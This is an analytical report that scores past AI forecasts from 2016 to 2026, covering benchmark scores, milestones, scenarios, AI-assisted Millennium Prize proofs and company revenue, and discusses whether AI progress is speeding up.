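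Four years is the lead time that matters most to a funder. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters predicted that the best MATH score on 30 June 2025 would be 52%. Steinhardt thought at the time that this was faster progress than he would have predicted. But the record had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). In log-odds, the forecasters expected a rise of 2.7 by mid-2025, about half the actual rise of 5.5 by the start of that year.

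Even on a benchmark with clear answers, whether a forecast came true can depend on the rules. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code. Commenters under Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether this result counted, since many of the problems come from contests that ban calculators.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and involved 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. When 38 of the 172 questions had answers, the organisers published the first scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

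Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Domain experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the outcomes on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages). Superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Both groups also forecast when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Domain experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

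If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about one in 500. They were surely not independent, since all four depend on mathematical reasoning or on general gains in language models. However closely they were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

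In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, as Steinhardt points out. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in the later stage, but the new forecasts were still too low.

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since superforecasters did worse than experts on the AI questions, they must have done better on some of the others. A funder can't assume that someone with an excellent general record will be good at forecasting AI, or that an AI expert's better record on four questions reflects greater skill at forecasting.

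Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen and about slow-changing quantities. The rules would probably have done much worse on MATH, where the early trend was nearly flat. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

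Discussion seems to have made at least one forecast worse. According to Cotra's review, the experts and the superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train. A commenter on the review, which is on Planned Obsolescence, wrote that the experts had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups exchanged arguments.

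### The milestones from 2016

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when 32 specific AI milestones would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

The combined forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave AI an even chance of being able to write, within 9.6 years (by 2026), a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Cotra thinks GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do this, so the forecast was about three years too late.

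The 9.6-year figure combines the answers of researchers who named a year with those of researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates. The median answer among those who named a year was seven years, which points to 2023. By that measure, the forecast was exactly right. But the 20 researchers' individual answers, reprinted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), ranged from one year to 20.

The accurate median may also have been partly luck. AI Impacts asked about the same milestones again in mid-2022, and Cotra reports that researchers still expected the essay to take years, but it arrived within months. Their forecast was worse than the earlier one, even though they had six more years of knowledge about the technology and were forecasting less than a year ahead instead of seven.

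The other writing milestone, a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list, was forecast to have an even chance by 2049. Nobody can score this yet, and "good enough" would be hard to judge unless such a book reached the list. Fifteen researchers named a year for an even chance, the earliest being 2026. The forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2050. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so that date is very probably more than twenty years too late.

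Levermore (2023) scored all 32 milestones as of February 2023, just before GPT-4 came out. He judged that models had reached ten of them and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). By this measure, the researchers were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

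Giving every milestone a 31% chance, to match the ten of 32 that were reached, would have scored almost the same as the researchers' 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, however, and Levermore rounded the researchers' probabilities down between the dates they gave, which probably made their score worse. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers did have some idea of which abilities would come first.

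Progress in text and code was faster than the researchers expected, and progress in games and robotics was slower. By Levermore's count, their forecasts made eight milestones more likely than not by then, and models had reached four of them. The four still missing were beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, outperforming novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry as well as a shop worker. Six milestones had come early, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

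Several of these verdicts are debatable. One milestone required a system to explain its choice of moves in a game concisely and completely. A comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* supports the verdict that models could do this, partly by citing a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all its moves until it started making impossible ones. Levermore himself thinks the number of milestones reached could be from seven to 15.

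### "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story about AI. In the story, companies earn enough from chatbots in 2023 to recoup training costs of more than $100 million. By 2025 the excitement has moved from bigger models to models that work longer before they answer, and in 2026 the AI assistant finally arrives.

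*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the forecast's chapters for 2022 to 2024. The table gives the results by year.

| Year in the story | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. That is still a good result for a story that Kokotajlo did not write as a list of forecasts, but it is hard to say how good, because some claims were vague, such as one that hype was building, and none had probabilities attached. The grader also spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Technical claims seemed to be more accurate than claims about society, and Kokotajlo seemed to underestimate the models.

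Kokotajlo graded the whole story himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He counts the rise of agents and assistants among his successful predictions. His largest miss was predicting that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political camps, each with its own technology. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did and the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought companies would train AI on video games and sell assistants that play them with users, but he hadn't worked out how much it would cost to process the images.

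Kokotajlo disputes that he overestimated AI's effect on the world. He thinks he was slightly too cautious about adoption, because he had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 and he says the number is already in the billions. He also did not predict self-driving cars or any GDP growth from AI by then.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story was less accurate than its reputation suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right" but then lists exceptions, including the propaganda and the date of American restrictions on chip exports to China. People also still discuss the story because it did well. Nobody has collected the other stories written in 2021 and graded them by the same rules, so it is impossible to tell how much of his record is due to skill and how much is due to the fact that one of many such stories was bound to do well.

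### Forecasts that were too bold

In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton's forecast was about what deep learning could do, but his advice also depended on how that would affect the need for radiologists. A program may beat doctors at spotting a particular disease on a scan but be unable to do the rest of a radiologist's job, and a hospital may not be allowed or willing to rely on it. If medical schools had followed the advice, patients would now be short of specialists, even if Hinton had been right about some kinds of scan.

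Other people expected artificial general intelligence too soon. Kokotajlo tells Collier that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and a few others at Anthropic and OpenAI thought it would already exist, but he says far more people dismissed the idea for years.

Progress was somewhat slower than Hypermind's forecasters expected on one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, which measures how well image classifiers label pictures altered to fool them.

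In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually captured. A general habit of underestimating technological progress therefore can't explain the low forecasts for AI benchmarks.

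### The direction of the misses

The table lists the forecasts that include a date, score or probability. For the 2016 milestones, the forecast is the year by which the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers.

| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | High-school history essay with high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 10 years |
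| AI researchers, 2016 | Concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | By February 2023 | 8 years |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | Early 2022 | Not by February 2023 | 6 years |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Story good enough for the bestseller list | 2049 | Open | 33 years |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Not for the whole job | 5 to 10 years |
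| Hypermind, 2021 | Best MATH score, 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 9 months |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best MMLU score, 30 June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | 9 months |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Best MATH score, 30 June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | Almost 4 years |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | Best MATH score, 30 June 2023 | Slightly above the outcome | 69.6% | 1 year |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | Best MMLU score, 30 June 2023 | Slightly below the outcome | 86.4% | 1 year |
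| Tournament, 2022 | MATH score reached in 2024 | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Happened | About 2 years |
| Tournament, 2022 | MMLU score reached in 2024 | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Happened | About 2 years |
| Tournament, 2022 | QuALITY score reached by mid-2025 | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Happened | Under 3 years |
| Tournament, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened | About 3 years |

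Forecasters generally underestimated scores on tests of language and mathematics, but researchers' predictions for when AI would fold laundry and play StarCraft were too early. Forecasters also tended to overestimate AI's effects in the world, with large exceptions. Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would use chatbots, and the tournament's participants underestimated how much companies would spend on training.

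The evidence somewhat better fits a different division, in which forecasters underestimated progress that needed only software, computing power and money and that people could use from a web browser, but overestimated progress that also depended on robots, new factories or changes in how an institution works. Kokotajlo rejects the general claim that optimists about AI underestimate how slow the physical world is, and chip factories are his only clear miss of that kind. With so few cases, this division is only a reasonable guess. If it holds, it would matter to a funder, because forecasts would be more likely to underestimate progress in drafting literature reviews and overestimate progress in running new laboratories.

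### Which forecasts get scored

A list of famous misses is a poor sample of forecasts. Cotra wrote her review because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised people, and part of her evidence is statements by prominent researchers that they were surprised. For example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Researchers who had expected such progress had less reason to say so publicly, and journalists had less reason to ask them.

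The choice of question can also make forecasts more likely to err in one direction. A record score cannot fall, so when the record on a benchmark is 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% can be too high by at most 5.8 points but too low by as much as 87. Lists of bold predictions tend to err in the other direction. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades 59 of the annual report's predictions from 2018 to 2024 as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Most of these predictions were that something unusual would happen within a year, so a miss usually means that less happened than the forecaster expected.

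Scoring long-range forecasts before their dates arrive introduces a further bias. If a forecast says a model will write a bestseller in 2049, a bestseller in 2030 would show that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2049. Anyone who scores such forecasts today will therefore find more events that came earlier than forecast than events that came later, even if the forecasters were unbiased.

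The best way to avoid cherry-picking forecasts is to fix a set of questions in advance and score all of them. Open Philanthropy commissioned such a set from Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Levermore's count also covers a complete set, and its errors roughly balance, with six milestones reached early and four overdue.

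Selection explains less of the tournament's result. Its organisers chose the questions in 2022 and scored all 38 that had come due, although their summary singles out four AI outcomes. A superforecaster's 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 was a specific forecast that could have proved accurate. But the tournament, Hypermind's contest and Steinhardt's forecasts all depend heavily on the MATH benchmark, and Minerva's jump in June 2022 affected all three. They are better evidence that forecasters missed one large advance in mathematical reasoning than that they will always underestimate progress.

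## How forecasts made since 2023 are turning out

People forecasting since 2023 had seen ChatGPT, so they knew how suddenly language models could improve. But almost all of their forecasts that have come due looked only one or two years ahead, so they tell us little about accuracy at four years. Forecasts for the end of 2026 come due in a few weeks. The main predictions in *AI 2027* and the panel forecasts for 2030 and later have not come due.

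### Benchmark scores a year or so ahead

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. The participants, most of them recruited through X and the AI Digest's newsletter, expected faster progress than AI researchers generally do. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042.

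| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
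| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though for FrontierMath this was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the score rose about twice as much in log-odds as participants expected. Some of them thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from o3's level by only about half as much as the median forecast implied.

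Two of the outcomes are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have done better. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test used to resolve the question was partly different from the one participants had made forecasts about.

Participants could also give 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. But everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so this is evidence from only five events. For revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome. Participants who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

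Forecasters did less well on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise in 2025, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put similar questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compares such forecasts with what happened. In his comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

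Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath was too low. He expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026, so the 94% isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures. Todd's forecast was also lower than the one AI Digest participants had made for the end of 2025, even though they made theirs months before he did.

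Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast in all three groups, but models reached 53% a year before that date. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd's forecast of six hours may be about right. By spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

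### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies, and Todd gives the median answer as about 2054.

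That answer is hard to reconcile with the same survey's date of 2042 for machines doing every task better than people, since proving theorems is a task. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected such a solution in 27 years, or in 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Researchers seem to have pushed back their date for mathematics even though they brought forward their date for all tasks.

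Other forecasters expected a solution sooner, though not in 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

Since September 2026, OpenAI and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, have claimed results on three of the seven problems. The most thoroughly checked is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge produced it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof.

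Such a check doesn't establish that the code proves the right theorem. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both that the proof is valid and that it proves the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, several separate proof checkers accepted the proof, and two independent tools compared the theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

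Mathematicians don't yet have an explanation, and Alpöge himself does not fully understand the argument. On 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on AI can win the prize.

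The evidence for the other claims is weaker:

- **Navier–Stokes, OpenAI.** OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal system had solved this problem about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nonetheless thinks the code does solve the problem.
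- **Yang–Mills, OpenAI.** This claim covers only the first half of a problem about the mathematical basis of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean code addresses the right problem. They don't claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof fully, and OpenAI had not released it when they announced their verdict.
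- **Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster.** They claim a stronger result than OpenAI's. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside the team had checked it two days after its release. It also depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet published, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out.

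Whether the old forecasts have failed depends on their wording. The Riemann proof easily meets LEAP's "substantially assist" criterion. Because Alpöge chose the approach, it may not meet the terms of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which require an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast for that question was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. OpenAI's system seems to have worked with less human guidance, so its Navier–Stokes proof could be the better test of unaided ability once mathematicians have checked it. Even if checking takes several years, the researchers' date of 2054 will almost certainly be decades too late.

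### AI 2027 against the calendar

Most of the quantitative predictions in the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, have proved too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimate that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They consider most of its qualitative predictions on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

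Each numerical prediction gets a multiplier, which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. Companies in the scenario reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months, until October, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

The overall pace depends on how the multipliers are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo first group their predictions into categories, which gives an overall pace of 58–66%. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. For example, suppose six predictions about revenue are on schedule, while one about software and one about valuation are running at 0.4 times the predicted pace. The average over the eight predictions is 0.85, but the average over the three categories is 0.6. Grouping stops a topic with many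 similar predictions from dominating the result, which is one reason Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer it. But it also gives a category with one doubtful measurement as much weight as a category with six good ones.

The result also depends on which forecast curve is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the original graph, which contained an error.

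In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their preliminary estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. Todd, citing a later update from their group, gives 70–90%. An event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in May 2028 at 65% of the pace, in December 2027 at 75% and around the end of June 2027 at 90%. The authors themselves forecast later dates than the scenario's, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean their forecasts were too early. But they are grading their own work, and Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

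### Predictions of specific events

Alongside her time-horizon forecast in January 2026, Cotra picked two tasks in each of five kinds of activity, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one that she thought had about a 20% chance. She scored these predictions on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two language models.

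| Activity | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A ten-minute film like those at festivals | Not done |
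| Game design | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead, but her probabilities look more accurate than that suggests. If they were right, AI would complete about four of the tasks she gave an 80% chance and one of those she gave a 20% chance by the end of December. It will reach exactly those totals if it manages the four-minute video but not the birthday party, and if the mathematics paper counts. The paper might not count, because several people told her that models find proofs but can't yet explain them well enough to write it.

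She also picked tasks that were easy to specify, which she thinks makes them easier for AI. The results are still useful to a funder because they show how uneven progress has been, with AI systems proving new theorems before anyone had documented one organising a party.

The State of AI Report also makes year-ahead predictions, and has now graded the ten from its 2025 edition as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its record since 2018 is now 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses in 69 predictions. The three editions since 2023 had 12 hits, nine partial hits and nine misses, so its predictions have not clearly become more accurate since ChatGPT's release.

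With half credit for partial hits, predictions in the editions up to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Many misses were wrong only about timing. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody did so in time, though its authors think someone has since.

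### What company leaders promised

In Todd's comparison, company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. He thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast pretty well.

Some claims were wrong by more than that. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. On any broad reading this was wrong, since Epoch's tests of ordinary office work in late 2026 still found no model that met its standard for an employee. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his forecast could still come true by the end of 2027.

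Todd's rule is of little use for a claim like Amodei's, because multiplying a three-year lead time by one to three gives any date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2033. Leaders also describe their targets differently. Commenters on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's March 2025 article, discuss two of Amodei's forecasts, one about a model that resembles a well-educated person in an hour's conversation and one about a "country of geniuses". Today's models arguably meet the first description, but that doesn't mean they meet the second.

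A few bold claims held up. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd gives two explanations for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue or slow to the older trend, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. He also thought in percentage points rather than log-odds, in which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

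The time-horizon forecasts fit the first explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives 1.6 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months gives 4.3 hours. The common forecast of three hours lies between the two. But even the faster trend gives only about an hour by April 2026, when models had reached three hours. Starting from Opus 4.5 exaggerates the acceleration, because its figure was low for such a strong model. Even so, expecting a return to the old trend can't have been the forecasters' only mistake. Todd agrees that he gave too little weight to a further speed-up.

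On FrontierMath, extrapolating in log-odds instead of percentage points would have removed only about four points of a 31-point error. In Epoch's tests, o3, which OpenAI had announced in late 2024, scored at most 18.7%, and the best model at the end of 2025 scored 40.7%. Extending that gain for another year gives 63% in percentage points and 67% in log-odds, but the best score was 94% by September 2026. The choice of scale matters far more when scores are close to zero or 100%. Near the top, extrapolating in percentage points makes forecasts too high, which may be why both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest's participants overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

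Neither explanation covers the Millennium problems. Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. *2025 in AI predictions* records a similar mistake by Jessica Taylor about a much simpler ability. In 2023 she thought models in 2025 would probably still fail some word puzzles that people find easy, such as writing 20 words with an exact pattern of repetitions. She has marked this as wrong and says she underestimated reasoning models in particular.

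Todd's "almost everyone" is also too broad. It fits the general panels and surveys well, but the AI Digest's participants were close on most benchmarks, and *AI 2027* overestimated progress. Both sets of forecasts came from people who already believed in fast progress. Todd's comparison also relies heavily on mathematics, programming and company revenue, where progress was quickest.

### Economic effects

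Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd expected the same, and says they were right. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but that the economic growth and job losses many of them also predicted have not appeared.

GDP and employment usually change slowly, so forecasting little change in them takes less skill than forecasting a jump in test scores. The result still matters to a funder, because the people who came closest on benchmarks had no comparable success in forecasting effects on society. The AI Digest's participants expected public concern about technology to reach about three times its actual level.

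AI companies' revenue is the major exception. Many of the AI Digest's participants assumed it would double or triple each year, but it grew 4.8-fold in 2025. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low. It forecast $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion.

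Revenue can grow rapidly while having a small effect on GDP. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and some of the money comes from abroad.

Use at work has also grown faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. LEAP's median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030. If the two measures are comparable, the share would need to grow about 26% a year from the end of 2025 to reach 18% by the end of 2030.

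## Whether progress will hold its pace, speed up or slow down

Todd's early-2025 forecasts were too low partly because he assumed a rate of progress between the fast recent trend and the slower older one. Anyone projecting to 2028 or 2030 faces the same choice, and a third, even faster rate is also possible. The table shows how much the projections depend on the rate chosen. Its starting point is the recent trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the top score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024.

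| Pace from now on | Gain in two years | Gain in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Half the recent pace | 14 points | 28 points |
| The recent pace | 28 points | 56 points |
| Double the recent pace | 56 points | 112 points |

If the rate doubles, two years will bring as much progress as the recent trend would have brought in four. Fourteen points is the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Fifty-six points is more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which took three and a half years. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain goes with one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 28 points would lengthen the horizon about 50-fold, and a gain of 56 points about 2,350-fold.

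### Finding a bend in a short series

To test for a change of pace, an analyst compares how well the whole series is fitted by one straight line and by two lines that meet at a chosen date, the breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst must check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose about 90% faster after a breakpoint in April 2024 than before it.

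The estimated change in pace depends on the choice of breakpoint. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the best fit will sometimes find a bend in pure noise. Placing the breakpoint at the end of a lull also makes the change look larger, and April 2024 followed a year in which the top score had hardly moved. Epoch's later fit, starting in September 2024, gives a steadier 14 points a year. Even within that period, record scores rose at about 20 points a year from December 2025 to April 2026 and about 10 from April to September, so an analyst who looked at only one of those stretches could conclude that progress had sped up or slowed down.

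Measurement error alone can produce differences of this size. Suppose five models are released at even intervals over a year, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which corresponds to a 95% interval about nine points wide. The fitted slope then has a standard error of about 2.9 points a year, so a true rate of 14 points a year could plausibly be estimated as anything from 8 to 20. With nine models over two years, the standard error falls to 1.2.

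A one-time jump in scores can also look like faster progress. If scores rise 14 points a year throughout, but the last three of the five models each score six points higher because of a one-time jump, the fitted slope for the year is about 21 points a year. A forecaster who treats 21 as the new rate implicitly assumes another six-point jump every ten months.

Weak early evidence of a change in pace sometimes proves correct, however. METR's original report mentioned that time horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate rested on only six data points, but METR's later figures of 2.9 and 3.6 months are close to it.

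### The case that the pace is holding

The best argument for a steady pace is that the trend continued through a large change in how companies improve their models. They moved from bigger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra still scored within about two points of the trend line that Ho and colleagues had drawn a year earlier. Each method may run into diminishing returns as the next one takes over, so that overall capabilities rise more evenly than the gains from any one method.

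OpenAI estimates that progress on its internal version of the index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year, but the difference is well within the error of a slope fitted to little more than a year of data.

Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, looked to many people like a break in the trend. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a graph by Naam to argue that the model was close to the trend on Epoch's index. Naam attributes the apparent break to Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which made Anthropic's own trend line steeper but not the line for the best model from any company. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the break still matters. Earlier Claude models did worse on the index than their general ability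 would suggest, and he expects Mythos to share that weakness. If Mythos caught up anyway, Anthropic's later models should do better than the company's old trend line implies.

These two readings imply different results for 2027. While Anthropic was behind, its faster improvement could not raise the top score. If it keeps improving at the new rate now that it is level with OpenAI, the top score will rise faster too. If the top score keeps rising by about 14 points a year, Anthropic was mostly catching up.

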